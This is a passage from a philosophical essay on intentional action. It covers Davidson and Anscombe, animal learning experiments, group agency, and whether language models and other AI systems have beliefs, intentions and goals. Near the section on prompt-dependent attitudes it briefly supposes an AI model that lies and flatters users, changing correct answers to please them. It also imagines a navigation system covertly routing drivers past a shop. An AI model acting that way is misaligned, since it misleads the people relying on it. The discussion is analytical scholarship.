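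But it is hard to decide which accounts are live. A single demanding account can prevent agreement that something acts intentionally. Goldstein and Levinstein concentrate on theories that explain representation in terms of physical processes, because it is difficult to say whether a machine could have representational or conscious properties that nothing more basic explains. That is a sensible way to limit an inquiry, but someone who believes in such properties will not feel bound by the result. A permissive account can prevent agreement that something does not act intentionally. If Dennett's view is live, we cannot even say that, on every account, a thermostat lacks beliefs.

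Agreement among the accounts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Philosophers adjusted them to fit many of the same examples, nearly all about adult human beings. If those examples encourage a mistake, all the accounts may share it. Many people found it obvious that doing something intentionally requires intending to do it until Bratman presented his video game example.

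Theories of intention that agree about one case can disagree about another that merely resembles it. A representationalist might say the keeper intends to follow the canal because of the route it stores, and a dispositionalist might say so because of how it behaves. If someone replaced the stored route with stiff steering, the two would disagree about whether the keeper still had that intention, even though a passer-by would notice no change.

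The proposal is therefore more useful for accepting claims than for rejecting them. If accounts with very different starting points all imply that the reporter acts intentionally, that is some reason to believe it. Disagreement among them about the switcher would not show that the switcher fails to act intentionally, and there may be no fact about whether it does. Dennett thinks that when someone deceives themselves or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a similar possibility, that language models are so unlike other minds that our present concepts do not clearly apply to them. In that case, they suggest, it might be better to ask how we should revise the concepts.

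## Testing animals and organised groups

Anscombe and Davidson shared the standard conception but disagreed about animals. Anscombe held that a cat stalking a bird acts intentionally, although it cannot answer the question "Why?" The cat crouches and creeps forward to get close to the bird, and we describe this in the same means-and-ends terms we use for people. Davidson held that acting intentionally requires a belief and that only creatures with a language have beliefs, so he concluded that cats do not act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he seems committed to saying they do not act at all, because on his definition every action is intentional under some description.

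### Davidson's argument about language

Descartes had already taken animals' lack of language to show that they do not think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* calls this his language-test argument. Davidson gave different reasons in his 1982 essay "Rational Animals".

Davidson started with an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog stands barking under the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog believes the cat is up the oak. But the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and the tree the cat climbed last time, which raises the question of whether the dog believes the cat is up the oldest tree in sight. With a person, we could settle this by asking, or by finding out what else they believe about trees, but Davidson thought that nothing in the dog's behaviour could settle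 it.

He did not regard this as conclusive. His main argument was that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. He supported the first step with the example of surprise. Someone who believes there is a coin in their pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised because they realise that their belief was false, and realising this requires a thought about a belief. For the second step, he argued that people grasp the difference between what someone believes and what is true by talking to each other about a world they share. He admitted that he did not know how to show that this was the only way to grasp it.

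Both steps are open to doubt. If the dog sniffs the oak, finds no scent and goes to the maple, it seems to have corrected a mistake. That requires something in the dog to change when the evidence changes, but it may not require the dog to think about its own beliefs. On the second step, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues reported in 2016 that apes watching a film looked towards the place where an actor wrongly expected to find something. If the apes were tracking the actor's false belief, they had some grasp of belief without language.

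Other critics think Davidson required too much of agents. Helen Steward argues that children recognise agents before they attribute beliefs to anyone, so the basic idea of an agent involves only simpler attitudes, such as wanting an object, together with control over one's body. Hans-Johann Glock accepts that agents act for reasons but thinks some animals do so without being able to think about their own thoughts. Human babies also lack language, and if neither they nor our animal ancestors were agents of any kind, it is hard to explain how rational agency develops in a child or how it evolved. The encyclopedia now describes scepticism about animal agency as "moribund".

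Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff take a more direct approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that we may attribute mental states to an animal if doing so best explains its behaviour. But it can be hard to tell which explanation is best. Kim Sterelny has argued that an explanation in terms of drives is sometimes as good as one in terms of desires. A desire represents the thing desired, whereas a drive can be a simpler mechanism. For example, a thirsty dog may want water, or a lack of fluid may just make it restless until it comes across water and drinks. Either way, we would see the dog wander about and then drink.

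### A test for belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to decide such cases by experiment. They argued that we should explain an animal's action as intentional only if there is evidence that it depends on a belief about what the action brings about and a desire for that outcome, working together rationally. If the action depends on both, the animal should behave differently when the action stops producing the outcome, and also when the animal stops wanting the outcome.

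Adams and Dickinson published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1981, and Perez and Dickinson (2019) use it to illustrate the method in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, either sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the kind that had come free. The experimenters then put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that now refused the pellets they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others.

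The final stage had to be run without pellets, because if pressing had still produced them, the rats could have learned during that stage that it now led to something nasty. Instead, they had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned later about the food, when the lever was absent. Comparing the groups also rules out a simple drive as the reason one group pressed less, since all the rats were hungry and all had been ill.

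A negative result is harder to interpret. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) gives the example of a rat that has learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. Dickinson and Dawson found that the rat works at a different rate when it is thirsty instead, but only if it has already tasted the rewards while thirsty. An experimenter who skipped this tasting step would wrongly conclude that the rat's behaviour did not depend on a desire.

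### When an action becomes a habit

Rats do not always pass the test. In 1982 Adams reported that after long training, rats no longer responded to the food's loss of value. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the pellets had made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. In the review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021), Mark Bouton explains the difference by saying that an animal has the goal in memory when it performs a goal-directed action, but not when it acts out of habit.

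In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi (2017) trained groups of 11, 11 and 10 rats to press for food over 2, 8 and 16 days respectively. Before the test, each rat had an hour to eat its fill of either the food it had worked for or ordinary chow. Only the rats trained for eight days pressed less after eating the food they had worked for than after eating chow. The groups were small, but the result suggests that rats may at first press without regard to the outcome, then press for its sake, and later go back to disregarding it.

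The way the rats earn their food matters too. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing a pellet, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as many. On an interval schedule, a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster soon stops helping. Perez and Dickinson express the difference in two formulas, where B is the rate of pressing and Y the rate at which pellets arrive:

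Ratio schedule: Y = nB

Interval schedule: Y = B / (tB + a)

Here n is the chance that a press pays off, t is the interval between pellets, and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose n is 0.1, t is one minute and a is 1. If a rat goes from 20 presses a minute to 40, its pellets per minute will rise from two to four on the ratio schedule, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 on the interval schedule.

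In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared ratio and interval schedules while matching the probability that a press would produce food. Making the food unattractive reduced pressing in the rats trained on the ratio schedule but not in those trained on the interval schedule. The result was the same when they matched the rate of food delivery. Perez and Dickinson conclude that animals learn what an action brings about by noticing that doing it more gets them more of the outcome. A separate habit system strengthens actions that food closely follows, and the two systems together determine how much the animal presses. This would also explain the effect of long training, because a practised rat presses at a steady rate and so no longer sees what happens when the rate changes.

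The effect has been hard to reproduce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally, including attempts to repeat an earlier study in which people pressed keys for M&M's and Fritos over one day or three. These failures don't show that people lack habits, since the tasks may have been too artificial or three days too short.

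The rat that presses for food it refuses to eat is much like the person who grinds coffee beans out of habit after giving up coffee. By Heyes and Dickinson's test, its pressing is not intentional. If the pressing is not intentional under any other description either, the standard conception implies that the rat has stopped acting, although it looks as active as it did a week earlier. Most people would more naturally say that the rat is still doing something, but no longer for a reason.

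### What passing the test would show

*Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes a later definition of Dickinson's, which requires representations of an action's effect and of the effect's value to interact "in a way that rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal". This is very close to Davidson's primary reason. If intentions are just desires and beliefs that cause action, there is a good case that a rat that passes the test acts intentionally. But the test provides no evidence that the rat has settled on a plan, or that it knows what it is doing in Anscombe's sense.

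Davidson could reply that the rat's representation of the lever is not a belief, since the rat has no concept of belief. But he didn't mention this requirement in 1963, and the representation does much of what he then wanted beliefs to do. The encyclopedia's entry on action oddly lists Heyes and Dickinson's 1990 paper among studies that seemed to support his view that animals lack beliefs. Perez and Dickinson write that forty years of evidence has shown that animals are capable of goal-directed action based on belief and desire.

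Allen and Bekoff objected to the test itself. They argued that no experiment can check a claim about one belief in isolation, because we can always rescue the claim by changing our other assumptions. They also argued that the test pays too little attention to how animals evolved and live. They cited an experiment in which Wayne Hershberger built a runway where a food bowl moved away from chicks when they walked towards it and approached when they walked away. The chicks kept walking towards it. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still have believed that approaching food is the way to get it, since they reached the bowl about 30 per cent of the time.

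Heyes and Dickinson accepted that no single experiment is decisive, but they answered the point about the chicks with data from a pigeon. The pigeon had learned that a small light signalled food, and it pecked at the light. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The light no longer signalled food, so the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but instead it made the pigeon peck again.

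This reply is strong because it also addresses the point about evolution. Approaching food nearly always works in the wild, so natural selection can produce animals that do it whether or not they understand why. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that we can tell the animals that understand from those that don't only where actions no longer have their usual results. Their test may still exclude too many animals, since an animal could have beliefs that the experimenters' apparatus gives it no way to act on.

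### Planning for breakfast

Some animals seem to act on desires they do not yet have. In 2007 Nicola Clayton, Dickinson and colleagues published an experiment with western scrub-jays, birds that hide food and retrieve it later. Each jay woke on alternate mornings shut in one of two rooms, one that always had breakfast and one that never did. One evening the jays unexpectedly had nuts they could hide, and they hid more of them in the room without breakfast. In a second version, both rooms had breakfast but always of different kinds, and the jays tended to hide in each room the food it usually lacked.

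If the jays were providing for the next morning, they had something like an intention for the future. Critics suggested simpler explanations, such as that the jays had learned to associate one room with hunger, or that they naturally spread each kind of food around. The second version of the experiment counts against hunger as the full explanation, but its results fit well with a tendency to spread food.

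Johan Lind developed a more general criticism in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). He simulated two other studies, one in which orangutans and bonobos appeared to plan and one in which ravens did. In his model, an animal learns the value of a situation from what follows it. The animal can therefore come to value keeping an object because doing so has led to food, without picturing a future use for it. The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies, and Lind concluded that we cannot rule out associative learning as an explanation.

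Devaluing the reward might help to test that modest conclusion. Suppose a raven keeps a tool only because past rewards have made keeping it valuable. If the food that the tool provides then makes the raven ill, the raven should go on keeping the tool until it learns that doing so is no longer rewarding. A raven that was planning to get that food should lose interest in the tool at once. But Bratman's theory requires more than foresight. A planner should also stick to its plan when another option becomes slightly better, and should avoid making conflicting plans. Angelica Kaufmann has argued that chimpanzees meet Bratman's conditions, though she does not credit them with conceptual thought.

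### Spiders and bacteria

A spider would probably fail Heyes and Dickinson's test, but it may still be an agent. In his 1978 discussion of guidance, Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is moving its legs. This is the same contrast as between raising an arm and having it go up, and we can see it without crediting the spider with beliefs or reasons. Frankfurt thought philosophers were wrong to tie action to capacities that only people have.

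In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed an account of "minimal agency" that applies even to bacteria. On their account, an agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. Many bacteria swim towards sugar by changing direction less often when its concentration is rising. In doing so, a bacterium regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that helps keep it alive. Barandiaran and colleagues say its goal is to continue to exist. It has this goal because of how its metabolism works, so it need not represent the goal.

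Schlosser's suggestion that intentional agency is one kind of agency among several accommodates these cases, and it also fits proposals by Butterfill and O'Brien. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill argues that there are at least two kinds of purposive action, because neither associations nor rationalising explanations account for every case. O'Brien draws a line between a bee and a cat. She imagines a bee that keeps trying to fly to some nectar despite clear evidence of a barrier, and doubts that it is an intentional agent. A cat stalking a pigeon, by contrast, gives up when it sees a large dog, then lies down and waits for the dog to leave. The cat does not think of the dog as a reason to retreat, as a child might think of an apple's belonging to a friend as a reason not to take it. O'Brien still counts both the cat and the child as intentional agents in a broad sense, and suggests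 that recognising reasons and making decisions could mark out narrower groups.

But this way of saving the conception limits what it can explain. The conception was meant to explain what action is, and its first claim is that every action depends on an intentional one. If the spider acts when it walks, and nothing it does is intentional, that claim is false. A defender can restrict the claim to creatures that can act intentionally, as Schlosser in effect does, but then something else must explain what the spider's walking has in common with ours. Frankfurt's idea of guidance is a natural candidate. But if guidance explains action in spiders, it is unclear why it should not also explain action in people, with reasons needed only to explain one sophisticated form of it.

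### Companies and committees

People also say that companies and governments act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes shared agency, as when two people carry a sofa, from collective agency, in which people act as a group organised by rules or procedures. Collective agency is the harder case for the standard conception because it raises the question of whether the group itself has reasons.

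In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that corporations have their own reasons. A corporation has what he called an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart that assigns roles and powers, and rules for recognising which decisions count as the corporation's. French's example was the Gulf Oil Corporation joining a uranium cartel. Each director may have voted to join for private reasons, such as a bribe or a wish to please a colleague. But if they voted according to the rules and in line with company policy, we can also describe what they did as the corporation joining the cartel for a business reason. French took this idea from Davidson. The directors raising their hands is one event, intentional under one description because of their own reasons and under another because of the corporation's.

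Davidson, however, redescribed things that one person does, while French used redescription to bring in a second agent, the corporation. A sceptic can accept that we talk about corporations this way and still ask whether the corporation's reasons are anything more than a summary of its members' reasons.

Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known argument that they must be something more. Suppose a charity's three trustees have to decide whether to open a shelter. They all agree that they should open it if and only if they can afford it and the town needs it.

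| | Can we afford it? | Does the town need it? | Should we open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each trustee's views are consistent, the charity would contradict itself if it adopted the majority view on every question. It would hold that it could afford the shelter, that the town needed it, that it should open any shelter that met these two conditions, and that it should not open this one.

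Changing the majority needed to win a vote does not solve the problem. Suppose the charity treats all trustees equally and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. Two trustees accept "we can afford it", two accept "the town needs it" and two accept "we should not open it", so the charity must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is inconsistent. If it rejects them all and has to take a view on each question, it must hold that it should open a shelter that it can't afford and the town doesn't need. In 2002 List and Pettit proved a general result of this kind for any group of two or more people whose procedure has to work whatever consistent views its members hold.

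To be consistent, a group must therefore give something up. The trustees could vote only on whether to open the shelter. They would then reject it, but the charity would have no reason for doing so, since only Ben thinks there is no need and only Carla thinks there is no money. Alternatively, they could vote on the two reasons and let the results decide. The charity would then open the shelter for a reason, although two of its three trustees think it should not. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitude on a question cannot always be a function of its members' attitudes on that same question. The group's attitudes still depend entirely on what its members think and do.

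This result matters for the standard conception because acting for reasons requires some consistency among attitudes over time. If the charity decided in January that it could afford a shelter and in February that the town needed one, it would have to open one in March or reverse an earlier decision. A funder trying to predict what the charity would do would learn more from its minutes than from the trustees' individual preferences.

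### Whether only the members intend

Many philosophers think that only individual people have intentions. Bratman showed that one can explain a lot without giving up this assumption. In his account of two people painting a house together, each intends that they paint it and that they do so partly because of the other's intention. Their plans fit together, and both people know all this. They have a shared intention that does not exist in a third mind.

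An individualist can say something similar about the charity. Amina, Ben and Carla each intend to follow a voting procedure and carry out the result. The result is an instruction to open the shelter, even if none of them would have drawn it up alone. People who toss a coin to choose a restaurant also follow an instruction that none of them chose, and nobody thinks that the group has judged one restaurant to be better. The analogy is imperfect because the trustees must keep their decisions consistent for the charity to function, whereas the results of coin tosses need not be consistent. Still, the individual trustees are the ones who notice and correct the inconsistencies.

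Another difficulty is that the charity's intention may seem to have nothing left to cause, since a builder puts up the shelter's walls because of the builder's own beliefs and intentions. List and Pettit answer by comparing the charity's decision to the heat of boiling water that cracks a sealed flask. A particular molecule strikes the glass where it breaks, but the heat also explains the crack, because in water that hot some molecule was almost certain to do so. Similarly, the charity's decision made it likely that some builder would put up the walls. This is a causal explanation much like Child's explanation of the broken glass by its fragility. It suits those who think intentions explain actions in that way, but it will not satisfy a causal theorist who thinks the intention must be an event that sets off the movement.

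Whether groups can have intentions therefore depends largely on what it is to have an attitude. An interpretivist has little reason to deny that the charity intends to open a shelter if that is the best way to make sense of its conduct. A representationalist could point to the minutes, which record the decision and guide what people do next, but would have to decide whether the minutes can represent anything for the charity or only for the people who read them. Anyone who thinks that intentions require conscious experience will probably side with the individualists, since the trustees have experiences but there is little reason to think that the charity does.

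## Arguments over whether artificial systems act intentionally

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List makes the same kind of argument about machines that he and Philip Pettit made about groups. We explain what companies do by crediting them with beliefs and goals, and he thinks we have good reasons to explain what many AI systems do in the same way. He holds that free will requires intentional agency, along with alternatives to choose from and control over what one does, but he does not try to settle whether any existing system has free will.

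### Explaining machines by their goals

List's account of intentional agency relies on beliefs and desires. For him, a belief represents how things are, and a desire represents a state of affairs to bring about. He also requires an agent's mental states to cause its actions, so his view is close to the standard theory. In his example, his intention to vote "yes" in a committee causes him to raise his arm if he would not have raised it without the intention, and if he would still have raised it, given the intention, in slightly different circumstances. An AI system controls its actions in this sense if the best explanation of them cites its goals and its representations of the world, not the details of its algorithm.

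Unlike Dennett, List treats the success of such explanations only as evidence that a system has beliefs and desires, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability.

List does not think that a simple chess computer makes choices, because we can describe it equally well without mentioning goals, as a mechanism that takes each position on the board to the next. No such description is practical for people, and List thinks the same could be true of a sufficiently complex AI system. But complexity can't be enough, because nobody can predict a storm molecule by molecule, and storms do not have goals. An explanation in terms of goals also has to succeed, for example by letting us predict what the system will do if we block its usual route.

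### Beliefs and plans in language models

Goldstein and Levinstein consider large language models from both interpretivist and representationalist points of view. Given some text, such a model computes the probability of each possible next word or part of a word. A chatbot adds one of the more likely words to the text and repeats the process. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act, because nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of representations and dispositions.

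They find strong evidence that the models represent things. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second program could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal states, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Other experiments suggest that such states affect what models write, as representationalists require.

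The evidence about action is less clear. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a person who lived entirely through text could not have beliefs and desires, so being limited to text may not rule them out for a model. Some models also control robot arms, and coding agents can use a computer to carry out long tasks. A coding agent breaks a task into parts, often writes out a plan, and tries something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes a file contains a mistake, wants to give the user a working program and intends to follow its plan.

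A coding agent is a better candidate for having intentions in Bratman's sense than a chatbot that answers one question. But a written plan is not enough for such an intention, since a system could write a plan and then ignore it.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is still an open question whether language models have the dispositions that beliefs and desires require. Users set the goals of coding agents, and a new session may start with no memory of the last one. Training, developers' instructions and users' requests may also give a system competing tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for representationalists to settle than for interpretivists, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model.

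### Degrees of agency

Some philosophers think it is more useful to describe what kind of agency a system has than to ask whether it is an agent. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) compares systems by how far they pursue goals, start and guide their own behaviour, affect the world directly, plan ahead and act for reasons. Of these dimensions, only acting for reasons corresponds to the standard conception. A system can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, a program that plays a video game may plan well but can affect only a virtual world.

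Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that whether a system has goals depends on how it learned. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, learned by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Its answers did not affect which photograph came next. Butlin thinks AlexNet, like a heart, has a function but no goals. Another program learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement, receiving rewards (changes in the score) instead of correct answers. Each move affected the situation it faced next, so it had to learn to make moves that would raise the score only later.

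The program did this by estimating the total reward it could expect after taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a). After each move, it adjusted the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose opening a door earns no points, and the program estimates the value of opening it at 2 and the value of the best action in the room beyond at 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so the program raises its estimate for opening the door. It learns to open doors because of what it can do afterwards, and according to Butlin this makes it an agent, at least in a minimal sense.

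But this program is like the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they would no longer eat. It stores a value for opening the door, not a representation of what is behind it. If the prize in the room became worthless, the program would keep opening the door until further experience lowered that value. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes a stronger claim about systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead, which is that we can reasonably say they act for reasons. Such a system represents where each action would lead and how good the result would be, so it could stop opening the door as soon as it registered that the prize was worthless. Butlin's view requires only something like Davidson's primary reason, not a separate state of intending.

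Dung replies that searching ahead shows only that a system controls its behaviour in a goal-directed way, which is what Heyes and Dickinson tested for in rats. Processes in a person's brain may calculate the results of arm movements without the person being able to experience or reflect on the calculations. Such calculations do not seem to be the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts intentionally if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. It must be able to combine these beliefs with different goals and adjust them in light of new evidence.

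Dung presents these conditions as sufficient but leaves open whether they are necessary. If reflection were necessary, cats and perhaps toddlers would not act intentionally. Davidson's requirement that agents have a concept of belief faced the same difficulty. So Dung has described a particularly clear way of acting for reasons, but has not shown that Butlin's systems don't act for reasons at all.

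### Sampling and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not agents of the kind that can be morally responsible. The argument starts from John Searle's distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something, not having an intention. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard has intrinsic intentionality. It means something to that person, who is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading has only derived intentionality, because it is about the temperature only for the people who use it. If it reads 22°C in a freezing room, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks that language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

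Keshet's account of intention combines Bratman's emphasis on commitment with the idea that agents understand what they are doing. Someone who intends to keep a promise sees themselves as committed to keeping it, and can recognise later if they have failed. A language model usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so it may give different answers to the same question. Keshet argues that this is not choice, because the system does not endorse one answer over another.

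This is right about sampling, but it does little to settle whether models act intentionally. Developers can remove the randomness by making a model always output the most likely word, and Keshet would not accept that this made it an agent. Randomness does not rule out agency either. If Schurger's model is correct, random fluctuations in the brain helped determine when Libet's participants moved, but the participants still moved intentionally.

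The argument therefore depends on the claim that a model's states have no meaning for the model itself. Keshet points out that the models learn statistical patterns in text and have little or no contact with what the text describes. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that there is text about cats because there are cats, so a causal chain connects cats to a model's internal states. Many models also process images, although Keshet cites evidence that they often rely on text and neglect the image. In later stages of training, developers often have a model produce its own answers and then reward the better ones, so Keshet's claim that developers do not use sampling in training is true only of the first stage.

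A defender of Searle could say that no causal chain, however long, makes a state mean something to the system that has it. But it is hard to say what would, other than conscious experience. If experience is what does so, the objection is a form of the view that only conscious beings can have intentions, which the standard conception does not imply. Even if Keshet is right about moral responsibility, language models might act intentionally, since a cat can do so without committing itself to anything.

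### Whose goals they are

Another objection draws on Kant's contrast between a watch and a living thing. A watchmaker gives a watch its purpose, whereas a living thing maintains itself and so has a purpose of its own. On this view, an intention is the pursuit of a goal that belongs to the agent. If acting requires such goals, a machine can work well or break down, but it can't do the wrong thing on purpose. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) likewise argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives, but they do not rule out that future systems could have it.

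*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025) accepts that people set most of the goals of present systems, but denies that agency requires a system to set its own goals. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose passenger gives it a destination. Passengers also give human taxi drivers their destinations, and the drivers still go there intentionally. Anscombe's man at the pump is only doing his job, but he pumps the water intentionally. The standard conception requires an agent to act for a reason, but not to have thought of the goal first.

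One could answer that the taxi driver adopts the passenger's goal to serve another goal, such as earning a living, and can refuse a fare. But the driver didn't choose to need food. People get many of their basic desires from evolution and upbringing, and those desires are still their own. Butlin argues that a history of learning can give a machine goals, much as natural selection gives organs their functions. Designers may choose what to reward without choosing what a system learns to do. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and made entirely new moves.

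AlphaZero found its own means, but its designers chose the end. Autonomy may require more, such as the ability O'Brien describes to resist a desire given by one's designer. But someone who cannot resist a single overwhelming desire may still act intentionally when they satisfy it. The objection therefore gives a reason to doubt that present systems are autonomous, but little reason to doubt that they act intentionally.

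The distinction between malfunctioning and doing wrong on purpose is still useful. If a navigation system sends people the wrong way, we can check whether its mistakes are scattered or consistently serve some aim, such as taking drivers past a particular shop. We also need to know whether the system represents that aim or whether someone has altered its map.

Sven Nyholm raises the related worry that machines typically act only when people tell them to. He therefore suggests seeing them as partners in collaborations that people start and supervise. List replies that a system can be an agent while it is working even if it is inactive the rest of the time, like an animal that hibernates. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long period and has to evaluate threats that nobody defined beforehand, and it would be misleading to say that such a drone acts only when someone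 prompts it.

### Attitudes that change with the prompt

A small change in the wording of a request can make a language model behave very differently. Keshet gives the example of a model that says people ought to keep their promises and later justifies breaking them, without reconciling the two. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. It matters to interpretivists because erratic behaviour is hard to explain as the pursuit of a goal, and to representationalists because a state that guides behaviour only under one wording hardly plays the role of a belief.

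Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so a chatbot may want to win at chess in one conversation even if it showed interest only in poetry in another. The second is that the model has a single goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and says different things because different users want to hear different things. Inconsistent answers may then be a sign that the model is lying rather than that it has no beliefs.

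The second reply could easily become empty. If we explain everything a model does by saying that it wants to please the user, we learn no more than when we say that the doodler wanted to doodle. The claim becomes interesting if it predicts something surprising, such as that a model will change a correct answer when the user seems disappointed with it.

The first reply is more promising, but it does not help if the system changes course within a conversation. How serious that would be depends on the account of intention. If an intention is a desire together with a belief, the two need to last only long enough to produce the action. Bratman's theory requires more, because a plan that collapsed whenever someone rephrased a question would be useless for coordination. A change of course is a problem when the new wording gives the system no reason for it, but not when the system has learned something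 new, since people also change their plans then.

Some of a language model's states seem more stable than others. List describes a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time that stayed much the same when the wording of the prompt changed. This is evidence that the models have something like lasting beliefs about where cities are. To act for reasons, a system also needs lasting goals, which the study does not show that the models have.

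### Which thing would be the agent

Suppose someone asks an AI system to move a website to a new server overnight. The system writes a plan and completes half of it, but the session ends. A second copy of the same model reads the plan and finishes the job. If something intended to move the website, it might have been the model, one of the running copies, the helpful assistant character the model plays, or the combination of model, notes and tools.

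The model itself seems the weakest candidate for being an agent. Considered as a file of numbers, it does nothing until someone runs it, and thousands of copies may be working on unrelated tasks at once. Butlin says that if artificial systems are agents, the agents are particular implementations of algorithms, not the algorithms themselves. Goldstein and Levinstein tend to think that questions about representation primarily concern the model, while questions about action concern the chatbot that developers build from it.

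A running copy is a better candidate, and it fits their suggestion that each session produces a new agent. But if each copy is a separate agent, neither moved the website alone. The first copy never finished what it intended to do, and the second took over a plan it had not made. This description is coherent, since a night nurse can take over from a day nurse in the same way.

A different problem is that the model may only be playing the assistant as a character. An actor who plays Hamlet does not intend to kill anyone, even though Hamlet does, and the assistant's intentions might be just as fictional. The best reply is that the system really moves the website to another server. If the goals we attribute to the character explain why it does so, and would explain how it got round an obstacle on the way, they function as real goals. Similarly, an actor who stabbed a colleague with a real sword,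 for reasons that fitted Hamlet's, could not excuse the act by saying that only Hamlet meant it.

List would identify the whole system as the agent. In his view, the computer that runs an AI system is like a person's brain, which is part of what makes the person an agent but is not itself the agent. That seems the best answer for the website, because the plan was in the notes and both copies used them. The notes then have much the same role as the charity's minutes, and they raise the same doubt about whether a record can hold an intention that belongs to the whole.

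Whether an intention belongs to a running copy of an AI or to the whole system may depend on the case. The distinction may not be useful when a chatbot answers one question, but when many copies share notes and divide up the work, the whole system may have plans that no copy has. Anyone who claims that an AI system intended something should therefore say whether they mean a copy or the whole system, and check that their evidence is about the one they mean. For example, a test of one copy's memory shows little about a system that stores its plans elsewhere.

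### Intent in law

Courts do not always need to know what was in a person's mind to decide whether that person intended something. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* cites *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement based on what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer. Courts also convict corporations of crimes by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company.

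Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for deciding who is bound, who is to blame and who bears a risk. They think that Searle's point about derived intentionality makes little difference here, since the law has never required intent to originate in the thing to which it attributes it. They propose that courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat what an AI system does as intentional:

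- how far it starts things and chooses means without human control
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard it is to explain its behaviour
- where people use it, since a lower threshold may suit medicine or products for children

Only the first two resemble the philosophical tests. The others concern the people who build, use or try to understand the system. The same chatbot could therefore count as acting intentionally when offered to children but not when offered to engineers, although nothing inside it has changed. Gervais and Nay accept such variation and say a system might meet the standard in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, but not in criminal law. This is reasonable for a legal rule, but it means a court's finding of intent would not be evidence that the system has intentions in the philosophical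 sense.

### Who is responsible

Gervais and Nay argue that attributing intent to a machine helps to hold its makers responsible rather than excusing them. If the law treats a system's behaviour as legally insignificant, developers, companies and users can each blame the system's autonomy for what went wrong. If the law instead treats the behaviour as intentional, it can attribute that behaviour to the people who designed or deployed the system, much as it holds employers liable for what their employees do. They would not make the AI system a legal person or give it rights. They compare it with an animal, whose keeper may have to pay for the harm it does even though the law does not ascribe intent to the animal.

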